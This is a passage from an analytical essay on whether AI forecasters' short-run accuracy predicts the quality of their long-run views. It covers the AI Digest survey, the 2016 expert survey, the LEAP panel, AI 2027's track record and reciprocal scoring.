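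The AI Futures Project is known for short timelines, and the results of its named staff show how gains and losses can offset each other. Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413 ranked forecasters, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. All three gained on Cybench, where progress beat the median forecast. Vollmer lost most on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo lost most on RE-Bench, in each case because they expected too much progress. Lifland listed only the staff who had agreed to share their names, so these high ranks are weaker evidence for short timelines than they may seem.

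Dividing respondents at 2030 also limits the comparison. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and another 40% expected it between 2030 and 2040, so about four-fifths of the "later" group still expected it within about 15 years. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research within a few years, would count among the people with longer timelines because his own median was around 2031. Only about a tenth of the respondents, roughly 40 people, expected HLMI after 2040. The survey therefore provides little evidence on whether people who expect HLMI in 2060 forecast better or worse than people who expect it in 2029.

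We can learn even less from this survey about whether accuracy is related to beliefs about catastrophe. Binksmith and colleagues wrote that they wanted to compare the accuracy of people with high and low estimates of the risk from high-level machine intelligence, as well as people with short and long timelines. Their May 2025 update compares the risk groups' forecasts on each question, but Epoch AI's article on the results breaks down the scores only by timeline. Beliefs about risk and timelines are different enough that we can't use the tie between the timeline groups to infer how the risk groups compared in accuracy.

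### Agreeing on scores and disagreeing about what they mean

As one might expect, people with longer timelines in this survey predicted slower progress on benchmarks. But a person can also have a long timeline because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to how close human-level AI is. Epoch AI describes disagreement about this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who co-founded the company Mechanize and has argued publicly for timelines of several decades.

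*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do all the work people now do remotely. Erdil argues that no benchmark measures that ability. He thinks people who extrapolate from AI's recent successes are extending a trend in how impressive the systems seem, and that it is unclear how impressive a system must be before it can do most jobs. He also doubts that AI will soon automate AI research, partly because real work is messier than writing code to a specification.

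Erdil prefers to extrapolate revenue. He estimates that remote work worldwide is worth about $20 trillion a year in wages. The revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its long-run exponential rate. He expects the growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, so his estimate is about 20 years. He still gives a 30% chance to full automation of remote work within ten years.

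Two people could therefore both have predicted 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and ended the year with their views as far apart as before. One might think a system with that score is nearly a software engineer, while the other might think it is good at a certain kind of exercise. METR, which evaluates AI systems, provides some evidence for the second view in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Software project maintainers would have rejected many AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. METR warns that a naive reading of the scores could overstate how useful the systems are. It doesn't treat the rejections as evidence of a basic limit on the systems' abilities, since the systems had no chance to respond to feedback as a human developer would.

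The SWE-bench forecast doesn't help settle who is right about this. If people with short and long timelines disagree mainly about what benchmark scores mean, their forecasts of those scores will be equally accurate, however well either group understands the long run.

### Revenue, public concern and risk levels

Respondents did worse on the rest of the survey, which was about AI's effects outside the benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the actual figure.

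An outdated starting figure accounts for part of the error. The survey listed the companies' current revenue as $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's figure from August 2024. The true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low because revenue grew nearly fivefold.

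Revenue is also closer to what Erdil thinks matters than benchmark scores are. Respondents who expected HLMI unusually soon still underestimated three AI companies' revenue. Someone who shares Erdil's method might see this as a reason to expect automation sooner, though the result concerns those companies' sales rather than Nvidia's. Epoch AI compared respondents with short and later timelines only on the benchmarks, so its comparison doesn't show whether either group was more accurate about revenue.

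By contrast, respondents overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and in late 2024 fewer than 0.5% named computers or advancing technology. The median respondent expected 2% by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was about 0.6%. Epoch AI's author suggests that many people just picked a small round number.

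There were also four questions about the danger levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its level for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. (OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could resolve that one.) The Brier score for these three medians is

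$$\frac{(0.60-1)^2 + (0.65-1)^2 + (0.30-1)^2}{3} \approx 0.26,$$

slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by answering 50% each time. The weapons question decides the matter. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected it to resolve as ambiguous, because OpenAI had changed its categories. Leaving it out improves the score to 0.14. With so few questions, one ruling can turn a good record into a poor one.

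### A record of one year

When people answered the survey also affected how skillful they looked. On December 20, 2024, partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, where the previous best had been 2%. The median forecast among people who had already answered was below o3's score, with a year still left before the deadline. People who answered afterward could take that score into account, but their forecasts were slightly too high.

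The rankings in the AI Futures Project's post suggest that people who answered after the announcement had an advantage. Kokotajlo ranked 41st overall but eighth among the 138 people who answered before it, so the top 41 included eight of those 138 people (about 6%) and 33 of the 275 who answered later (12%). If people with short timelines were more or less likely than others to answer early, this would also have affected the comparison of timelines, but the published averages don't show in which direction.

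Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI timelines, was among those who did well despite answering early, and came third. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had been too optimistic on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She first blamed her revenue forecast of about $17 billion on misreading the question as one about total revenue for the year, but then realized she had probably just multiplied the survey's outdated figure by the growth she expected.

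Her next set of forecasts went wrong in the other direction. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year AI systems would be able to complete about half of the software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The best system at the time could complete about half of the tasks that take an expert about five hours. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the forecast seemed clearly too conservative by early March. Lowering her benchmark forecasts because of her 2025 record would have made them less accurate.

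Judging forecasters on a single year of AI progress generally has this problem. Whether their forecasts were too high or too low depends heavily on how fast the whole field moved that year, and the next year's pace may be different. A second survey, which closed on January 25, 2026, asked about developments by the end of 2026. People who took part in both will soon have two years of results, which should help distinguish good judgment from a single correct guess about the pace.

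The sample would still be narrow. Most respondents were junior and worried about AI, and they had probably read many of the same arguments. Even if accuracy and timelines were related among AI researchers or economists in general, the relationship could be hard to see among people this similar to one another.

### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

An older survey allowed a longer test, though of a different kind. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a 2016 survey in which AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked 352 machine-learning researchers about HLMI and 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. For each milestone, researchers estimated the number of years until AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of achieving it.

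Patrick Levermore (2023) of the research organization Rethink Priorities checked these forecasts six and a half years later. The survey had counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could achieve it within a year of trying, so he treated the results as a test of forecasts for the first five and a half years. He judged that AI had reached ten of the milestones, including writing simple Python programs and winning at poker, while the researchers' median answers implied about nine. He calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for those medians.

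He then worked out how the researchers would have scored if they had expected everything sooner or later:

| Version of the forecasts | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Every milestone 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| Every milestone 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
| Every milestone 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| Every milestone 1.5 times later | 0.26 or 0.27 |
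| Dates shuffled at random among the milestones | 0.31 |

Levermore gives both figures for the version with dates 1.5 times later. The researchers' actual forecasts did best, and he takes this as a slight reason to trust their other forecasts.

Levermore made the faster and slower versions, however, by multiplying everyone's median dates by the same number. He didn't compare researchers who had short timelines with researchers who had long ones, so we can't tell from his analysis whether either group was more accurate. It is evidence about the pace that the researchers as a whole expected.

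The comparison is fragile even as evidence of that. The gap between the researchers' score and the score for dates 1.2 times later is 0.04, or about 1.3 points of squared error over 32 milestones. Levermore rounded each forecast to one of the probabilities the survey had asked about. For a milestone that AI reached, a forecast of 10% adds 0.81 points and a forecast of 50% adds 0.25, so two or three milestones moving from one to the other are enough to produce the whole gap. He also changed his mind about two milestones after first publishing the analysis, which moved the researchers' score from 0.19 to 0.21. In the comments on a cross-posted version, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, a reader argued that ChatGPT could already write a good high-school essay. Levermore calculated that accepting this would leave the researchers' score at 0.21, with scores of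 0.27 for dates 1.5 times sooner and 0.28 for dates 1.5 times later.

Most of the researchers' success came from getting the total number of milestones about right. Someone who knew only that about nine of the 32 would be met, and gave each one a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. The researchers' knowledge of which tasks were easier for AI barely improved on that score, though Levermore's rounding, which he says penalizes them unfairly, may have hidden a modest advantage.

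Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the 2016 forecasts separately and also found them well balanced, with six milestones expected too early and six too late. The next survey, in 2022, suggests that this balance may have been luck. AI Impacts asked the same questions of researchers chosen in the same way, and by Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than they expected and none arrived on time or late. The median forecasts for five of the nine had been between four and ten years, but ChatGPT reached those five about three months after the survey closed. The researchers also expected AI to win at poker in 2027, although it had already done so in 2019.

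Only 45 of the 740 people in the second survey had taken the first, so the two surveys mostly measured different people. Alexander's explanation is that respondents who haven't thought hard about a task choose a number of years that sounds right for its difficulty. They would say a moderately hard task is five to ten years away no matter when they were asked. That happened to be about right in 2016 but was much too long by 2022. If he is correct, the earlier survey's good score reflects when AI Impacts ran it more than what the researchers knew.

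It is also hard to decide which long-run forecast the good short-run score would support, because the same group of researchers gave two. According to Alexander, the 2016 researchers gave a median date of 2061 for HLMI, which the survey defined by tasks, and 2138 for machines that could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people.

Levermore wrote that accuracy on the nearer questions isn't clearly a good predictor of accuracy on the further ones, and that he had found no evidence either way. A comparison with the AI Digest survey supports his caution. By his figure, the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected HLMI around 2056, while AI Digest's respondents expected it by 2030. Both groups were about right over the period that could be checked, so groups that forecast well in the short run can still differ by about 25 years on when HLMI will arrive.

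Some of the 2016 survey's longer forecasts can now be checked, and at least one was badly wrong. The median researcher expected that AI would not be able to produce and prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals until 2066. By the summer of 2026, *Hurtling through 2026* was describing AI proving dozens of specialized theorems. AI may still need people to choose which theorems are worth proving, but the forecast was decades too late for the proofs themselves.

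## How groups with different long-run views have fared since 2025

Researchers could compare individuals in the XPT and the AI Digest survey, but more recent evidence mostly compares whole groups: superforecasters, AI experts, the general public and the people who run AI companies. These groups expect different things from AI in the long run, but nearly all of them have underestimated its short-run progress since 2025. The groups that expected the most progress generally came closest. This ranking is only weak evidence that their long-run views deserve more trust.

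### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Many of the group forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. Another 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions. The institute sends out five or six questions roughly every month and plans to continue for at least three years. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and the median superforecaster spent 90, so lack of effort probably won't be the reason if superforecasters do worse on AI.

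The design fixes some problems with the XPT. Panelists answer all or nearly all of the same questions, without teammates who might influence them. The sample of experts is still imperfect. By a loose definition, 28% of those who responded had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Giving these people less weight hardly changed the results. Staff at the leading AI labs made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who responded.

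In the first three surveys, superforecasters and experts mostly agreed, and where they didn't, the experts tended to expect more progress. The public usually expected less than the experts. The widest gap was between the panel and the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The average LEAP expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures on its own. One panelist called that scenario "unhinged". (Strictly, the question asks what panelists will say in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its launch post, after a critic pointed out an error in how it had presented the answers.)

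### Forecasts that events have overtaken

Few LEAP questions have formally resolved, because most ask about 2027, 2030 or 2040, but some forecasts have failed well before their deadlines. For example, a forecast that the best score on a test will be 75% by the end of 2030 is already too low if a system scores 94% in 2026. The writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with outcomes this way in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), including forecasts he had made himself as a LEAP panelist. The table combines his figures with those of the Forecasting Research Institute.

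| Question | Median forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% by the start of 2026 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
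| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | Experts 20% | AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecasts date from the summer of 2025, when LEAP gave the best score so far as 19%. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel but still expected only 32% by the end of 2026, which AI systems passed before 2026 began. AI Digest's respondents had done much better about half a year earlier, with a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025. They generally had short timelines, but they may also have had a better starting point, because many of them answered after OpenAI had reported a score of 25%.

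On LiveCodeBench Pro, the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025. However, a reader of the institute's post counted only 15 problems in the hard set, so 14% is about two correct answers, 33% is five and 53% is eight.

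The third row of the table uses METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long each software task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds 80% of the time. The best system had a time horizon of 1.5 hours when LEAP's survey opened on April 20, 2026. Three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two medians.

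Experts disagreed widely about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, only one of which had been solved when LEAP began. A quarter of them gave AI a 30% chance or less of solving one or substantially helping to solve one by 2040, and another quarter gave at least 81%. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. He also cites a survey from December 2024 in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind.

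LEAP panelists may have underestimated generative AI use because they were given too low a starting figure, not because they expected slow growth. Most expected generative AI to assist with about 4% of US work hours by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. But the survey gave panelists a figure of 2% for late 2024, and a later version of the same research implies it was about 4.1%. If the figures are comparable, panelists expected use to double, but it grew by only about 40%.

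Counting forecasts before their deadlines also overstates the share that are underestimates. The best score on a test can only rise, so a forecast for 2030 that is too low can be proved wrong in 2026, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until 2030. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be an overestimate. This bias can't explain misses as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it could make the overall pattern look more one-sided than it is.

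### Todd's ranking

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most over 18 months. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders mostly expected slightly too much. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that what the leaders said would happen in six months will take six to 18 months.

Todd's comparison is informal. He chose which forecasts to discuss, and most concern AI's abilities or revenue, which grew quickly. He didn't apply a scoring rule to every forecast from every group. He also has a stake in the result, since he argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. To his credit, he reports that two of his own five forecasts were much too low. The other three landed within the ranges he had given.

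The company leaders are the hardest group to place. Their public statements often lack probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them, and the result depends on which statements one picks. In December 2024 Elon Musk called it "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected human-level AI in perhaps five to ten years. Todd's rule of thumb also allows for a larger error than it may seem. Something predicted in six months that arrives in 18 is only a year late, but it took three times as long as predicted. If a five-year forecast were off by the same factor, the event would arrive in 15 years.

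On at least one question, superforecasters expected faster AI progress than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon on METR's measure by 2028, while the median expert expected it by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. If progress on this measure stays fast, the superforecasters will look more accurate than the experts on that question.

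Todd's explanation of his own errors suggests that benchmark forecasts may have little to do with someone's deeper views. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also thought about scores on the wrong scale. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterward. Anyone could make the same corrections without changing their mind about whether advanced AI will be dangerous.

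He also agreed with most forecasters that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on economic output or employment, and so far it hasn't. People who think AI's abilities will take decades to transform the economy have predicted benchmark results badly, but their main claim, which is about the economy, hasn't yet been shown to be wrong.

### How *AI 2027* compares

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described month by month how AI might advance from 2025 to superintelligence. The scenario was their best guess, and many readers thought it extreme. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, estimated that the quantities it had forecast were progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. On this measure, a development predicted for 12 months after publication that took 16 months would count as 75% of the predicted pace.

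The accuracy of AI 2027's predictions varied a lot between quantities. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Progress on METR's time horizon was either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on whether one uses the trajectory the forecasters' model implied or the one they had published by mistake.

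The result also depended on the averaging method. Averaging within categories first gave between 58% and 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project considered the lower figures more informative.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the overall pace at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some of that increase comes from new data, but they had also stopped counting some older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, when SWE-bench Verified had fallen far short. They also acknowledge clear misses. Their largest numerical error was to overestimate growth in public attention to AI, much as AI Digest's respondents did, and they wrongly expected the Chinese government to consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026.

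Even so, AI 2027 was closer to events than most forecasts. If progress ran at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, events took 1.1 to 1.4 times as long as it implied. The median LEAP expert expected FrontierMath scores to take about five and a half years to reach 75%, but they took at most about 15 months, which is at least four times as fast. This comparison overstates the difference, because it sets the scenario's average against one of the panel's worst forecasts. AI 2027 was too cautious about revenue, though, even in late 2026. According to Todd, it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

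The AI 2027 scenario also differs from its writers' timeline forecasts. It described the path they thought most likely, and 2027 was their most likely year for human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later. Someone can think 2027 is the most likely single year and still think human-level AI will probably arrive after it. The scenario's accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of how accurate its writers' timelines are.

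### How the groups changed their minds

LEAP repeated one of its first questions in April and May 2026, about nine months after panelists had originally answered it. The question asks how important AI will be by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Credit cards are at level 7, a technology of the decade. Electricity is at level 8, a technology of the century, and agriculture is at level 9. These are the average expected levels among people who answered both times:

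| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which halved the gap between them. Individually, 74% of panelists stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The institute didn't test whether the panelists with the worst short-run forecasts were the ones who moved, so it's unclear how much the misses contributed to the change. Panelists had also seen nine months of new AI systems, which could have changed their views.

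The same survey included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined it as a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The question resolves only if most LEAP panelists agree that such a system exists. The median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

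Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't. Someone with the experts' median answers reaches an overall 50% chance of AGI when the conditional probability is $0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5\%$. Those answers put the conditional probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall 50% date is around 2057. The superforecasters' answers are still a large change from the XPT. In 2022, the XPT's superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for a much less demanding system, 14 years later than the AI experts did. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, but superforecasters apparently no longer give later dates than experts.

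The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked for the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's answer was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Suppose an expert gives these median answers, treats slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities, and raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 50% after a run of badly wrong forecasts. Their overall estimate would rise from $0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 2\% = 3.6\%$ to 6%. This increase is meaningful but much smaller than the differences between people who disagree about AI risk.

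Superforecasters were also slightly more worried than experts about smaller disasters. They gave a median probability of 70% that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Experts gave 62% and the public 35%.

The AI Futures Project changed its dates faster than the panel did. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, meaning the point when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By August his median was November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030.

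Even a group known for short timelines was surprised by how fast AI progressed. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months before, their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive in the group. They now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress.

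### Why group rankings say little about individuals

Suppose AI experts forecast benchmarks better than the public and worry more about catastrophe, but within each group the more accurate half and the less accurate half give the same estimates of risk. A researcher who pooled the two groups would find that more accurate forecasters worry more, but comparing two experts' track records would not help predict which of them worries more. The pooled correlation could simply reflect who goes to work on AI, as it could for the XPT's AI experts.

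Statisticians can split the relationship into two parts. If $A$ is a person's accuracy, $V$ is their long-run view and $G$ is the group they belong to, then

$$\text{Cov}(A,V) = \text{E}[\text{Cov}(A,V \mid G)] + \text{Cov}(\text{E}[A \mid G],\, \text{E}[V \mid G]).$$

The first term is the average relationship within groups, and the second is the relationship between the groups' averages. Todd's ranking is relevant only to the second, and with just four groups, accuracy and long-run views could easily correlate by chance. Even so, they don't correlate neatly, since the superforecasters rank below the experts but have a slightly earlier median date for AGI.

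The groups also overlap a great deal, so knowing which group someone belongs to reveals little about what they expect. Across LEAP's questions about AI progress, Murphy and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen expert expected faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. Excluding ties, their figure works out to about 58%, compared with 50% for two identical groups.

Scoring individuals on LEAP's questions would help, but the results from 2026 could make those scores misleading. When a result is higher than almost everyone's forecast, as on FrontierMath, ranking people by accuracy is the same as ranking them by how much progress they expected. People who expect fast progress in the next year probably also tend to expect AGI early, so an analysis of such questions could easily find that accurate forecasters have shorter timelines, even if they have no better judgment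 than anyone else. Questions on which the result falls in the middle of the forecasts would be a fairer test. In AI Digest's survey, results often fell between the forecasts of people with short and long timelines, so either group could do well.

One existing LEAP comparison of individuals avoids this problem, though it covers only the public. Murphy and colleagues took 832 public participants who had earlier answered 24 questions about events less than six months away, such as the closing price of Meta's stock on a particular day. They split these people into a more accurate half and a less accurate half and compared the halves on 68 forecasts of AI progress. The halves showed no statistically significant difference on 50% of the forecasts. The more accurate half expected less progress on 28% and more on 22%.

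If the more and less accurate halves had identical views, only about 5% of the forecasts should have differed significantly, so accuracy was probably related to some difference in outlook, though not consistently to optimism or pessimism about AI. The 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, and many are low, middle and high estimates of the same quantity. If accurate forecasters gave narrower ranges, for instance, their low estimates would be higher than other people's and their high estimates lower, which would count as expecting more progress in one case and less in the other. Murphy and colleagues plan to investigate the causes.

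They also plan to test whether accuracy on LEAP's AI questions correlates with particular long-run views about AI, and expect much more precise results than the XPT's as questions resolve in 2027 and 2030. Because 339 experts have mostly answered the same questions, it should be possible to look for a relationship among experts alone.

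## Predicting other forecasters as a substitute for known outcomes

By 2030 LEAP will have given researchers many more outcomes to score, but none from 2100. Instead of waiting, researchers can ask people to predict each other's forecasts and score those predictions as soon as everyone has answered. In the XPT, people with high peer-prediction accuracy, meaning they predicted others' forecasts well, gave much lower estimates of long-run risk than people with low accuracy. This result favors the skeptics only if people who predict other forecasters well also tend to predict real events well.

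### How reciprocal scoring works

The XPT used a method called reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). Its basic form has three steps:

1. The organizers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two teams that work separately.
2. Each person predicts the median of the other team's forecasts.
3. The organizers calculate the medians and pay people more the smaller the squared distance between their prediction and the other team's median.

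Suppose the five members of one team put the chance of some disaster by 2100 at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 10%, so their median is 2%. On the other team, Dana predicts that this median will be 3% and Eli predicts 8%. They miss by one and six percentage points, so their squared errors are 1 and 36, and Dana earns more. The organizers can pay them both the same day instead of waiting until 2100.

Paying people once the outcome is known would be slow, and for extinction it would also distort their answers. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares the problem to forecasting a firm's bankruptcy. A forecaster paid only if the firm survives does best by reporting no risk.

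Forecasters who are rewarded for predicting each other's answers have no obvious reason to work out the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each could write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. If the prize is for agreeing, they earn as much by all writing 0 as by all writing 500 million. This can be fixed by making sure everyone knows that at least one forecaster will do the modeling. The others then have to do it too in order to match that forecaster's answer, provided they all expect careful work to lead to the same answer.

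That last condition is doubtful for AI risk, because the AI experts and the superforecasters in the XPT still disagreed widely after months of work.

Private knowledge is another difficulty. Lehmann gives the example of a person paid for labeling a picture the same way as a stranger. If she recognizes an Iberian lynx but doubts that the stranger will, she should write only "lynx". Karger and colleagues think large teams can fix this. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding some obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. But a person who finds the article won't move the team's median without convincing their teammates.

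### When everyone makes the same mistake

In Karger and colleagues' mathematical model, each forecaster receives a noisy signal of the truth, and the errors in these signals average out to zero. The method can fail badly if they don't. Let $\theta$ be the true value, $b$ an error that everyone shares, and $\varepsilon_i$ the individual error of forecaster $i$, whose forecast is then

$$f_i = \theta + b + \varepsilon_i.$$

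In a large group the individual errors roughly cancel, so the median is close to $\theta + b$. A forecaster's distance from the median is about $\varepsilon_i$, but their distance from the truth is $b + \varepsilon_i$, so the peer score doesn't measure $b$. A forecaster whose individual error cancelled the shared one would be exactly right but get a poor score.

Forecasters shared a large error on the XPT's AI questions. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and it did. If the organizers had used reciprocal scoring on that question, a participant who answered 2.3% would have received a perfect score for matching the superforecasters. Against the actual outcome, the same answer would have had a Brier score of $(0.023-1)^2 \approx 0.95$, where 1 is the worst possible.

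The XPT partly avoided the lynx problem by asking participants for their own forecasts and, separately, for what they thought superforecasters and experts would say. Someone who put the risk of extinction from AI at 20% could get an excellent peer score by knowing that most people disagreed. But separating the questions doesn't remove the shared error, because participants are still predicting other people's opinions.

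### Evidence from short-run questions

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on ten questions that resolved within a month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned 1,284 people, recruited online, to three groups. The first group competed for $100 prizes by trying to forecast accurately. The second competed for the same prizes by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The third group's prizes went to people drawn at random.

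| Group | Median error, middle estimates only | Median error, full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes drawn at random | −0.34 | −0.32 |

On people's middle estimates, paying them to match superforecasters worked as well as paying them for accuracy. Both groups beat the third by nearly 0.2 standard deviations of the third group's scores. When the researchers also counted people's low and high estimates, paying for accuracy worked better (p = 0.03).

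This is good evidence that the incentive improves forecasts. It's much weaker evidence that the people best at predicting their peers are also best at predicting events, because the experiment compared groups working under different rules. Lehmann adds that the participants may have assumed the superforecasters were close to the truth. If so, predicting the superforecasters' answers was nearly the same task as predicting what would happen. In the XPT, participants also had to predict the answers of a group they might have thought was badly mistaken.

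In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues describe the two kinds of accuracy as "highly correlated, at least in the short run", and cite the 2021 experiment. Hadshar also says there is evidence of a correlation on short-range questions, but that it's unclear whether it extends to long-range ones. Neither gives a figure for the correlation.

Results for related methods are mixed. Lehmann describes an experiment on unlikely events in which scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved accuracy about as much as scoring them against outcomes. This is encouraging because extinction is also unlikely. But in a study of Australian box-office revenues, people were much less accurate when their pay depended on being close to the median than when it depended on the true figures. The two schemes used different questions, though, and those paid on the true figures may have been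 easier. After reviewing more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check, Lehmann calls the evidence for them "sparse and weak", though he finds the early results for reciprocal scoring very promising.

An ordinary track record is a high standard for any substitute to meet. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), forecasters' accuracy in one tournament season had an average correlation of 0.70 with their accuracy in the next. The scores took account of how many questions people answered, so some of this consistency may be in participation rather than judgment. Peer prediction is attractive because it is faster. According to Telling the Future's *the forecasting proficiency test*, it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, and in the Good Judgment Project that took a full nine-month season.

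### Better peer predictors in the XPT gave lower risk estimates

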